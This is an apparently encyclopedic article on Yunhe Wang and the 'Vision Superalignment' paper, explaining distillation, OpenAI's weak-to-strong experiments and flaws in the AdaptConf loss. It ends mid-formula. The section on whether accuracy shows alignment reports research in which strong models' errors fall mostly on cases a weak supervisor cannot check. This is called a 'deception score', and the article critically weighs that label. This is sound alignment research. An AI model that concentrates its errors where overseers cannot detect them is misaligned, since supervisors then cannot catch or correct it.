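# Yunhe Wang and Vision Superalignment: Weak-to-Strong Generalization for Image Models

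## Yunhe Wang's career and his group's work on knowledge distillation

Yunhe Wang is a Chinese computer scientist who directed Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research centre, until March 2026. He is the last and corresponding author of *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a February 2024 preprint on whether a weak image classifier can usefully train a stronger one. Jianyuan Guo and Hanting Chen contributed equally as lead authors, so the ideas are the group's rather than Wang's alone. The work grew out of knowledge distillation, a technique in which one neural network learns to imitate another's predictions. The group published two papers on distillation in 2023.

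### Career

Wang, born in 1991, studied mathematics at Xidian University and completed a doctorate in intelligent science at Peking University in 2018. According to Securities Times's *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元*, Chao Xu and Dacheng Tao supervised him, and his subjects included computer vision and model compression, which means making networks smaller without losing much accuracy. He came to Noah's Ark as an intern in 2017 and joined Huawei the following year. He held posts in algorithm development and technology management before becoming the lab's director in March 2025, according to Li's (2026) *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*, published by the Chinese news service Yicai.

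His team's best-known design from those years is GhostNet, a lightweight network architecture for devices with little computing power. As director he also worked on Pangu, Huawei's family of large language models, and led the release of version 5.5 in June 2025.

A month later, some developers alleged that the parameters of Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei's openly released model, looked too similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Noah's Ark lab denied plagiarism, saying that some underlying components drew on open-source projects and that it had followed the licences. Huawei maintained that it had trained Pangu independently on its own Ascend chips, but DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, reported that anonymous internal posts then alleged continued training on competitors' models. The dispute has not been publicly resolved.

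Wang confirmed his resignation on 28 March 2026. His startup, Jiyuan Lvdong (TokenRhythm in English), was founded on 8 April. Wang is chief executive, and Kai Han, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is chief technology officer. By June an angel round had valued the company at 100 million dollars, Li reported. It builds software that chooses among many AI models at each stage of an agent's task, balancing quality against cost. It raised more money in August at a valuation in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Leiphone's *独家丨王云鹤创业估值数亿美元，押注多模型 Harness和 Agent-Native Model*. In September it signed a partnership with the computing-infrastructure firm Infinigence AI, according to TMTPost's *基元律动与无问芯穹就Token供给等达成战略合作*.

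### How distillation works

An image classifier takes in a picture and produces a score for each possible class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum. Suppose a classifier has three classes (car, truck and cat) and gives a photograph of a car the scores 4.5, 2.2 and 0. Softmax converts these to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. These three probabilities are the classifier's soft label for the photograph, and its hard label is the most probable class, "car".

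Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$$

Here $p$ is the network's set of probabilities and $q$ is the target. When the target is the dataset's own label (the ground-truth label), $q$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Only one term of the sum is then nonzero, so the loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class.

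In distillation, a network called the student trains on targets that come wholly or partly from a second network, the teacher. Suppose the probabilities above are the teacher's, and two students both give "car" a probability of 0.70. Student A puts 0.25 on truck and 0.05 on cat; student B puts 0.05 on truck and 0.25 on cat. Against the ground-truth label, both have a loss of 0.36, so training on that image does not favour A over B. Against the teacher's soft label, A's loss is 0.48 and B's is 0.60, because the soft label includes the information that this car looks more like a truck than a cat, which a one-class label leaves out.

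When the teacher is confident, that extra information has little effect, since 0.09 and 0.01 contribute little to the loss. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who gave distillation its usual form in 2015, addressed this by dividing every score by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 4$ the teacher's probabilities become 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, so the resemblance to a truck has a much larger effect. The student's scores are divided by the same $T$ during training, and $T$ is set back to 1 afterwards.

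Soft labels can also reduce the effect of a teacher's errors. If a teacher gives the car photograph 0.48 for truck, 0.46 for car and 0.06 for cat, its hard label is wrong, but its soft label still puts nearly half the weight on the correct class. This matters little in ordinary distillation, where a large, accurate network teaches a small copy that can run on a phone, but much more when the teacher is weaker than the student.

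### The group's two papers of 2023

Four of the six authors of the 2024 paper (Guo, Han, Chang Xu and Wang) had already written two distillation papers with Zhiwei Hao of the Beijing Institute of Technology. In May 2023 Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VanillaKD*, asked whether the many refinements that researchers had added to Hinton's method were worth having. They proposed no new method. They took the plain version, whose loss is

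$$L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{cls}}(p^s, y) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{kd}}(p^s, p^t)$$

where $p^s$ is the student's prediction, $p^t$ the teacher's and $y$ the ground-truth label, and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The first term is a classification loss such as cross-entropy. The second measures how far the student is from the teacher, typically by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the student cannot change.

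They then compared plain distillation with two newer methods, DKD and DIST, under the training recipes of earlier papers and under stronger ones with longer training. They used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images, and ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million. The table shows how many percentage points lower plain distillation's accuracy was than that of the better newer method.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Gap, earlier recipe | Gap, stronger recipe |
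| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 1.41 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 4.66 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 1.31 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32×4, ResNet-8×4 | 2.99 | 2.25 |

The advantage of the newer methods nearly disappeared on ImageNet but persisted on CIFAR-100, even though the stronger recipe for CIFAR-100 ran for 2,400 passes through the data instead of 240. Hao and colleagues called this the "small data pitfall". A researcher who tests only on CIFAR-100 may develop a method whose benefit disappears at scale. The warning is also relevant to their later work, since the 2024 paper makes many of its comparisons on CIFAR-100.

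The same paper also reports how much a better teacher helps. A ResNet-50 student reached 80.55% on ImageNet after 300 passes with a teacher of 82.83% accuracy, and 80.89% with a teacher of 88.39%. Raising the teacher's accuracy by more than five points therefore raised the student's by only about a third of a point, though the difference grew to 0.66 points with four times the training. With no teacher, the same student reached 79.80%. These results suggest that a student's accuracy is only weakly related to its teacher's, but they are not evidence about weak teachers, because both teachers were better than the student.

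The other result comes from removing the ground-truth labels. With the stronger teacher, the student reached 80.87% on soft labels alone and 80.89% with both kinds of label. After 600 passes, the figures were 81.65% and 81.68%. A very accurate teacher makes the dataset's own labels nearly redundant. I would not expect this to hold for a teacher less accurate than its student, because the ground-truth labels would then correct errors that the teacher cannot.

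Later that year the group studied distillation between teachers and students of different designs. Image classifiers can be convolutional networks, which work up from small patches; transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another; or MLPs, which are built from plain fully connected layers. In *One-for-All*, Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured how similarly these designs represent the same images internally. Networks of the same design had similar features at similar depths, but networks of different designs had very different features. This is a problem for "hint-based" distillation, which trains the student to copy the teacher's intermediate features as well as its final predictions.

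To solve this, they split the student into four stages and attached small branches that each predict the class. Training pushes every prediction towards the teacher's final prediction, which guides the student's intermediate stages without making them copy features that do not fit its design. They remove the branches after training, so the branches add no computation when the student runs.

Differences between designs also show up in the soft labels. A convolutional network may rate a vehicle as about equally likely to be a car or a truck, Hao and colleagues suggested, because it picks up local details such as round wheels, whereas a transformer may separate the two by overall body shape. A student of one type can therefore find the other's soft labels misleading. To limit the damage they increased the weight on the correct class, $\hat{c}$, according to the teacher's confidence in it:

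$$L_{\mathrm{OFA}} = -(1 + p^t_{\hat{c}})^{\gamma} \log p^s_{\hat{c}} - \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} p^t_c \log p^s_c$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary distillation, in which the correct class gets a weight of 1 from the ground truth plus the teacher's probability for that class. With $\gamma = 2$, the weight rises from 1.9 to 3.61 if the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, but only from 1.3 to 1.69 if the teacher gives it 0.3. The 2024 paper also uses confidence to set the balance of the loss, but this earlier formula needs the ground-truth label to identify which class to favour.

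Across combinations of the three designs, the method improved students by up to 8.0% on CIFAR-100 and up to 0.7% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable, given what the group had found in May about small datasets.

### Weak teachers before 2023

The distillation loss does not require the teacher to be better than the student, and several researchers had tried using weaker teachers to train stronger students before OpenAI framed weak supervision as a question about controlling advanced AI. Guo and colleagues cite two of these earlier studies.

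In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then trained a new network of the same design to match its outputs. The second network often did better than the first, in both image classification and language modelling. One possible explanation, as in the car example, was that the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information about which things look alike. Another was that the teacher's confidence acts as a weight, so that clear images count for more than ambiguous ones. To separate the two, Furlanello's team shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the classes it had not ranked first, which destroys the information about resemblance. Students still improved on their teachers, so resemblance could not be the whole explanation.

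Qizhe Xie and colleagues added unlabelled data in *Self-training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* (2020). Their teacher learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, then labelled 300 million more images. A student at least as large as the teacher trained on both sets, then became the teacher for another round. The final model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues attributed much of the gain to noise. The teacher labelled clean images, but the student had to reproduce those labels from distorted ones with parts of its own network switched off at random, so it could not succeed just by copying the teacher. The extra images and the student's greater size also helped, which makes this a less direct test of what a weak teacher contributes.

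The most direct precedent is *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2020), in which Li Yuan and colleagues reversed distillation by having small networks teach large ones. The large networks improved. Students also improved when their teachers' training had been cut short, leaving the teachers far less accurate than the students. Such teachers probably have little knowledge to pass on.

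Yuan and colleagues' explanation was that distillation acts partly as label smoothing, an older trick that discourages overconfidence by moving a little of the target's weight from the correct class to all the classes equally. The algebra is short. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so at temperature 1 a weighted sum of the ground-truth loss and the teacher loss equals a single loss against a blended target:

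$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p^s) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p^t, p^s) = \mathrm{CE}(\alpha y + (1-\alpha)p^t,\; p^s)$$

If $p^t$ is a uniform distribution, the right-hand side is label smoothing. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the teacher from the car example gives a blended target of 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005, which is still mostly the ground truth. Yuan and colleagues replaced the teacher with a hand-designed distribution and got gains comparable to those from a real, stronger teacher.

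This result makes it harder to attribute a student's improvement to knowledge gained from a weak supervisor. If the student also sees the ground truth, a weak teacher may help only by softening labels that were already correct. This explanation does not apply to a student that sees only the weak teacher's predictions, because it has no ground-truth labels to soften. OpenAI's December 2023 experiments focused on that case.

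## How OpenAI posed the weak-to-strong problem and how Wang's group restated it

In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI published experiments on what the company called superalignment, or aligning AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. At the time, developers steered language models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The method depends on raters who can recognise a good answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably check whether that code was safe to run or did what the user had asked.

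OpenAI's researchers had no superhuman AI to test, so they built an analogy with existing models. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman AI.

### OpenAI's design

Each experiment has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground-truth labels. Then have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels, with no ground truth.
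3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

Step 1 needs fresh examples because a model labels its own training examples unusually well, having already seen the answers. Its real weaknesses show only on new examples. In one task, the team trained the small model on half of the data and had it label the other half.

The result of the three steps is a single number, the performance gap recovered:

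$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from true labels. When the weak model's accuracy is close to the ceiling, the denominator is small, so a fraction of a point of accuracy can change PGR a lot.

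It is not obvious that PGR should ever be above 0, since training pushes the student to copy the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct labels. Burns and colleagues hoped it would be because the student is pretrained. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether code follows instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task requires, which OpenAI called eliciting what the model already knows.

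### What OpenAI found

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The team converted 22 language benchmarks to two-way choices. On these, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers even where they contradict the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. The loss helped most when the two models were far apart in compute and slightly hurt the smaller students.

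The other two tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size but was near zero with the smallest teachers. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Reward modeling had the worst results and is the task closest to how developers align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

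They also named two ways in which their analogy might make the results look better than they should. One is imitation saliency. A future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may easily copy human errors. The large models in these experiments were bad at copying small ones, and the larger the student, the less often it repeated its teacher's mistakes. To test how much this mattered, the team wrote the weak model's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it. The encouraging language results therefore depend heavily on the student being bad at imitating its teacher, and there is no good reason to expect that to last.

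The other is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text very probably included people's answers to simple science questions like those in one of the benchmarks. An ability that humans demonstrate in the training text may be much easier to draw out than one that no human has.

### OpenAI's test on images

To avoid the leakage problem, OpenAI ran an experiment in computer vision. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used DINO, a pretraining method that learns useful features from images without class labels, so human answers could not have leaked into their pretraining.

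AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers froze each DINO network and trained only a linear classifier on top of its features, then tested it on the remaining 10,000 images.

| DINO student | AlexNet | Student on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

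The larger student, a vision transformer, gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap because its ceiling was much higher. The networks were frozen, so training on AlexNet's labels could only change how the classifier used their existing features. This makes the experiment a very clean case of elicitation, but it does not test imitation saliency, since nothing in DINO's training would make it good at predicting AlexNet's errors.

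Guo and colleagues do not discuss this experiment, although it is the nearest precedent for their paper. They credit OpenAI with showing that the approach works in natural language processing and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning claim is slightly inaccurate, because Burns and colleagues trained reward models but left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows.

### The restatement for vision

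The Huawei paper appeared two months after OpenAI's. Its abstract describes superalignment as research into evaluating and optimizing the near-superhuman abilities of large models. The introduction adds control to evaluation and optimization, and gives the aim as aligning superhuman models "in a way that maximizes their learning from human input".

OpenAI asked whether a weak supervisor can direct abilities that a strong model already has. Guo and colleagues instead treat the strong model as a learner and the weak model as a source of training signal. Under their definition, a method that made a classifier more accurate would count as progress even if it gave nobody more control over the classifier.

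Other researchers have also defined superalignment as a learning problem. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it as learning at scale from noisy labels when the task is too complex for human experts to label and the model is stronger than those experts. (This is Yingkang Wang of Tsinghua University, not Yunhe Wang.) They link this to keeping such models safe and controllable, and they treat human oversight and the evaluation of alignment as research problems alongside weak-to-strong generalization. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet don't meet the condition that the task be too complex for humans to label, since human labels serve as the correct answers for both.

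Guo and colleagues argue that vision was early to reach the superhuman stage, because convolutional networks surpassed people on ImageNet in 2015. The paper they cite, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported a network whose five best guesses missed the correct class for 4.94% of test images, against 5.1% for a human. The human figure came from one trained annotator choosing among 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. The Microsoft team cautioned that the result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. Confirming a label is also much easier than producing one, since someone who could not name a breed can still compare the picture with a reference photograph. People can therefore check the answers of a classifier that beats them on this test, which they could not do with the million lines of code.

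The group then had to define "vision foundation model." They considered models that match images with text, such as CLIP, image generators, and models built for many visual tasks at once, such as Segment Anything, which outlines objects without special training for each kind. They chose backbones pretrained on ImageNet, which are general-purpose networks that researchers fine-tune for particular tasks, because their criterion was that a model perform well across a broad range of visual tasks. After fine-tuning, backbones do well at classification, detection and segmentation. Researchers have also developed many ways of pretraining them, and they often serve as one branch of a larger vision-language model.

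That is a reasonable definition, but most of the paper's experiments do not use models that meet it. In the main CIFAR-100 and ImageNet comparisons, the students start from random weights. Only the transfer-learning experiments start with a pretrained backbone, a ViT-B that learned to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled ImageNet pictures (masked autoencoding, or MAE). This setup is very close to OpenAI's DINO test, which used a transformer of the same class, also pretrained without labels.

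### Where the two designs differ

| | OpenAI | Huawei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student at the start | Pretrained | Random weights in most experiments, pretrained ViT-B in transfer learning |
| Labels for the student | The teacher's only | The teacher's plus ground truth in most experiments, the teacher's only in some |
| Examples the teacher labels | Held out from its own training | No held-out split described |
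| Yardstick | PGR | Accuracy gain over the teacher, or over the student trained without one |
| Goal | Elicit what the student already knows | Raise the student's accuracy |

Burns and colleagues distinguished their work from earlier studies of born-again networks and noisy-student training, because the students in those studies started from random weights and had ground-truth labels. Guo and colleagues build on the same two studies, and most of their experiments use the older setup.

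A student with random weights has no prior knowledge to elicit, but it can still beat its teacher, possibly because it filters out random errors in the teacher's labels. OpenAI saw this effect when it took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the researchers instead used errors that the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on its teacher. Filtering out noise is useful to an engineer, but it is not evidence that weak supervision can elicit abilities a model already has.

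The missing split could matter even more. In distillation, the teacher usually labels the images it was trained on. Suppose a teacher gets 72% of new images right but 95% of its training images. If it labels the training images, the student learns from labels that are 95% correct, so the student scoring 78% on new images is poor evidence that it overcame a weak teacher. Guo and colleagues do not describe how they handled this. The omission matters most for their teacher-only experiments, which are otherwise the closest to OpenAI's design.

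The gaps between teacher and student are also smaller in Huawei's experiments. OpenAI wanted a gap like the one between a third-grade supervisor and a twelfth-grade student. In most of the Huawei pairs, the student trained without a teacher beats the teacher by at most about 14 percentage points, and in two pairs it is slightly behind. OpenAI's larger DINO student had a ceiling 18 points above its teacher, AlexNet.

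Still, it would be unfair to hold the Huawei paper to a standard that OpenAI did not meet. Burns and colleagues also measured accuracy, which they took as the goal for reward modeling, and their own vision test was ImageNet classification. They listed usefulness with present-day models as an advantage of their setup, and thought that if their findings never proved useful with such models, that would be a sign they were on the wrong track. But in the same passage they warned that alignment researchers often put usefulness today ahead of resemblance to the future problem, and that warning applies to the Huawei version.

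OpenAI's team also listed assumptions that must hold for accuracy on such tasks to help with alignment. One was that a pretrained model has no long-term goals, and so no motive to mislead its trainers. Another was that concepts such as honesty are natural enough to the model for a weak supervisor to elicit them. Guo and colleagues state no such assumptions. These assumptions hardly matter for an image classifier, so experiments on image classifiers cannot test them.

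### Whether higher accuracy shows alignment

Average accuracy can rise even as the remaining errors shift to cases where mistakes do more harm. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined which cases the models got wrong. They followed OpenAI's design with smaller language models, which learned to judge which of two replies was less harmful. They then gave the student a second objective that conflicted with the first. In one version, the loss rewarded a harmful judgement whenever the student already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpfulness, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

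To sort the resulting errors, they trained both the weak and the strong model on ground-truth labels. They counted a test case as known to a model if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Their "deception score" is the share of conflict-induced errors on cases known to the strong model but not to the weak one. If the second objective turns 100 right answers into wrong ones, and 30 of those are on such cases, the score is 0.3.

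Students mostly beat their teachers on accuracy, sometimes even with the conflict present. Yet the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained students, including the newer Mistral-7B, directly on preferences. Giving the student only examples that the teacher had labelled correctly and confidently did not help. Inserting a middle-sized model between teacher and student helped somewhat.

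"Deception" is too strong a word for this. The weak model's labels are uncertain or wrong in the region where it is ignorant, so training does the least there to hold the student to the right answer. A competing objective would do most of its damage in that region even if the student had no strategy. The failure of the filtered examples also fits this reading, since filtering removes whatever guidance the student had on those cases. Yang and colleagues accept a version of this point for students trained without a conflicting goal, where they could not separate deception from the effect of bad labels. But they show that, for one of the teachers, the score grows faster than the region, so the region's size does not fully explain the increase.

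The finding matters even with the word removed. A supervisor can catch mistakes on cases it understands, but these mistakes fell disproportionately on cases it doesn't. Guo and colleagues report overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the teacher could have caught their students' remaining errors. An easy way to find out would be to score the students separately on the test images the teacher gets right and on those it gets wrong.

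Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found another case in which accuracy on ordinary images misleads. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, they report that the standard weak-to-strong method transfers knowledge between vision-language models on clean images but typically falls short on adversarial ones, images deliberately altered to make a model err.

The term has also kept its double meaning. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* (2025) justifies its experiments by the need to align commercial models with user intent and prevent harmful outputs, though its task is classification. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the technique as a practical training method, because models that learn from human ratings of video quality generalize poorly to new kinds of video.

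### Wang's public statements

Searches in Chinese and English found no statement by Wang about alignment, AI safety or AI risk. The 2024 paper, which he wrote with others, is the only known text on superalignment with his name on it. His other public writing is technical, such as a January 2026 essay on diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of producing them one after another.

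According to 快科技's *华为多名AI人才离职创业！90后 "盘古少帅" 新公司估值达1亿美元* (2026), Wang addressed the dispute over Pangu's originality on Huawei's internal network. He acknowledged that the team had not built Pangu entirely from scratch, but defended its use of open-source components. His views on the risks of advanced AI, and on OpenAI's reasons for studying weak supervision, are not on record.

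## How the adaptive confidence loss works

A student trained on a weak teacher's labels can copy the teacher's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues saw this happen in reward modeling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the true labels often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels. Students also tended to agree with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is only possible if they had copied some of the errors.

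OpenAI's remedy, which the Huawei group then modified, was to mix the student's own answers into the labels it trains on.

### OpenAI's confidence loss

Let $f$ be the student's soft label for an example and $f_w$ the weak teacher's. A hat marks a hard label, so $\hat{f}$ puts all its weight on the student's top class. With the target written first, as before, the loss is

$$L = (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(f_w, f) + a\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}, f)$$

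The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second makes it more confident in the answer it already prefers. By the same algebra that linked distillation to label smoothing, the two terms collapse into one:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big((1-a)f_w + a\hat{f},\; f\big)$$

The student trains on a mixed target, a weighted average of the teacher's soft label and its own hard label.

At $a = 0.5$, the student's preferred class gets at least half of the mixed target, whatever the teacher's label is. An example on which the two disagree therefore cannot, by itself, change the student's answer. Training on other examples can still change it, because the student uses the same weights for all of them.

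That would work badly at the start of training, when the student's answers are poor, so Burns and colleagues raised $a$ from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

They also added an adaptive threshold. Their language tasks had two classes in equal numbers, so they set the cut-off between "yes" and "no" in each batch to make exactly half of the student's hard labels "yes". Without something like this, a student that reinforces its own answers could drift towards always giving the same answer. The threshold made little difference in most of their experiments but a large difference in a few. They noted that it is practical only when there are few classes.

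### The two losses in the Huawei paper

Guo and colleagues use OpenAI's loss as a baseline, which they call AugConf. Their printed equation fixes $a$ and leaves out the threshold and the warm-up. Dropping the threshold is reasonable for datasets with 100 or 1,000 classes, where the student's hard label can be its top class. The warm-up matters more because most of the paper's students start from random weights. On CIFAR-100, such a student initially picks the right class about 1% of the time, and at $a = 0.5$ half of the training target would come from that pick. If the experiments followed the printed equation, AugConf is a weaker baseline than the loss OpenAI used.

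The group's objection to AugConf was that one value of $a$ has to serve for every image. Sometimes the teacher is wrong and sometimes the student is, and nothing in the training data shows which. They proposed to use confidence as a guide. Their loss, AdaptConf, replaces $a$ with a weight $b(x)$ computed for each image $x$:

$$L_{\mathrm{AC}} = (1-b(x))\,\mathrm{CE}(f_w, f) + b(x)\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}, f)$$

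$$b(x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}, f))}{\exp(\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}, f)) + \exp(\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}_w, f))}$$

The rationale is that a model is confident when its soft label is close to its hard label. The cross-entropy between the two is 0.01 if the student gives its top class a probability of 0.99, and 0.92 if the probability is only 0.4. Guo and colleagues say that the weight lets the student rely on whichever prediction is the better guide, its own or the teacher's.

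Neither equation includes the ground truth, so combined training needs a separate term for it. The paper's appendix sets the distillation loss weight to 1 for the few-shot and noisy-label experiments. If the ground-truth loss has the same weight, the true class always gets at least half of the overall target. AugConf and AdaptConf then differ only in how they divide the other half, so teacher-only training shows the difference between them more clearly.

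### What the printed weight does

The formula for $b$ simplifies a good deal. Let $p$ be the student's probability for its own top class, and $q$ its probability for the teacher's top class. Cross-entropy against a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that class, so at temperature 1

$$\exp(\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}, f)) = \exp(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \exp(\mathrm{CE}(\hat{f}_w, f)) = \frac{1}{q}$$

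and therefore

$$b = \frac{1/p}{1/p + 1/q} = \frac{q}{q+p}$$

When the student and teacher prefer the same class, $p$ and $q$ are equal and $b$ is one half. When they disagree, $q$ is smaller than $p$ and $b$ is below one half. Contrary to the stated rationale, the more confident the student is in its disagreement, the closer $b$ gets to zero and the more of the target comes from the teacher.

For example, if the student's soft label for an image is cat 0.7, dog 0.1 and other 0.2, and the teacher's is dog 0.6, cat 0.3 and other 0.1, then $b = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125$. The teacher's soft label gets seven eighths of the weight in the target, and the full target is dog 0.525, cat 0.3875 and other 0.0875. Training therefore pushes the student towards "dog", even though it gave "cat" a fairly high probability. With AugConf and $a = 0.5$, the target for cat would have been 0.65.

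The result changes when the student is less certain. The table compares several cases with the same teacher label, including a version of AdaptConf that negates each cross-entropy in the weight.

| Loss | Student's soft label (cat, dog, other) | Weight on own label | Target (cat, dog, other) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugConf, $a = 0.5$ | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 |
| AdaptConf as printed | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.3875, 0.525, 0.0875 |
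| AdaptConf as printed | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 |
| AdaptConf, signs reversed | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.9125, 0.075, 0.0125 |

The printed formula reinforces the answer of the student that barely prefers "cat" but pushes the student that strongly prefers "cat" towards "dog". The teacher's class has the highest value in the target whenever the teacher's margin (here 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3) is larger than $q/p$, which is 0.14 for the confident student and 0.89 for the unsure one.

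The weight $b$ depends on the teacher's top class, not on how confident the teacher is in it. A teacher that gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 produces the same $b$ as one that gives it 0.35, as long as "dog" is the top class for both.

The printed formula could still be useful, though for a different reason from the one the group gives. When student and teacher agree, the target is half the teacher's soft label and half a hard label for the class they both chose. If both chose "dog" in the example, the target for "dog" would rise from the teacher's 0.6 to 0.8. When they confidently disagree, the loss is close to plain distillation. So AdaptConf sharpens the labels that the two models agree on, which are more likely to be correct, and leaves the others mostly unchanged. This caution suits a student that starts with random weights, because it is worse than its teacher early in training, but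 it is less suitable for a student that has overtaken its teacher and will be right in many of the disagreements.

### Whether the formula is a misprint

This analysis relies on the published equation, and the group's released code may compute the weight differently. Reversing the signs would turn $b$ into $p/(p+q)$, which rises with the student's confidence as the rationale requires, so the published signs may be a mistake made in writing up the paper.

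The appendix also suggests that the equations omit part of the implementation. It lists a "threshold" of 8 and 0.25 for the two stages of few-shot learning and 0.5 for noisy labels, but doesn't explain what the threshold applies to. Neither printed loss includes a threshold, and 8 is too large to be a probability.

On the other hand, a later paper that cites Guo and colleagues uses a weight that moves in the same direction as the printed one. Cao and colleagues, who train models to judge video quality, add a term that rewards confident predictions. They set its weight by a similar ratio of exponentials, with the student's uncertainty in the numerator. The weight rises when the student is unsure and falls when its predictions conflict with the weak labels. Unlike AdaptConf as printed, their version has a warm-up over the first tenth of training.

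Guo and colleagues' measurements of $b$ fit the printed formula. They computed $b$ for validation images using checkpoints from four stages of a CIFAR-100 run in which a ShuffleNet-V1 taught a ResNet-32×4. The share of images with $b = 0.5$ grew during training. They took this as a sign that the student was improving and agreeing more with the teacher's correct classifications.

Since $b$ is exactly 0.5 when the two models choose the same class, the chart in effect counts how often they agree. This teacher is right on 72.4% of the validation images, so a student that is getting more accurate will agree with it more often. Some of those agreements will be shared mistakes, which also give $b = 0.5$.

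However, the measurement does not settle which signs are correct, because even with the signs reversed, $b$ would be one half wherever the models agree. The two formulas differ on the remaining images, where $b$ should be below 0.5 under the printed formula and above 0.5 under the reversed one.

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification*, a paper from another group, offers weak evidence that AdaptConf shifts weight to the teacher when the student disagrees with it. In the paper's main comparison, AdaptConf stayed close to plain distillation, while OpenAI's loss fell far below plain distillation on infographics and quick sketches. But on a second dataset AdaptConf was about two points better than plain distillation, and the paper does not give the AdaptConf formula it used.

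### The robustness claim

Guo and colleagues present AdaptConf as a way to avoid tuning $a$ by hand. To test this, they varied $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9 for AugConf and the temperature $T$ from 0.1 to 8 for AdaptConf, using several pairs of networks. AdaptConf's accuracy was higher on average and fluctuated less than AugConf's, so they concluded that it is more robust.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the two settings do different things. Moving $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9 takes the student from near-plain distillation to training almost entirely on its own guesses. Nobody would expect the second extreme to work well. If the temperature also applies inside the weight, as the paper's description implies, then

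$$b = \frac{1}{1 + (p/q)^{1/T}}$$

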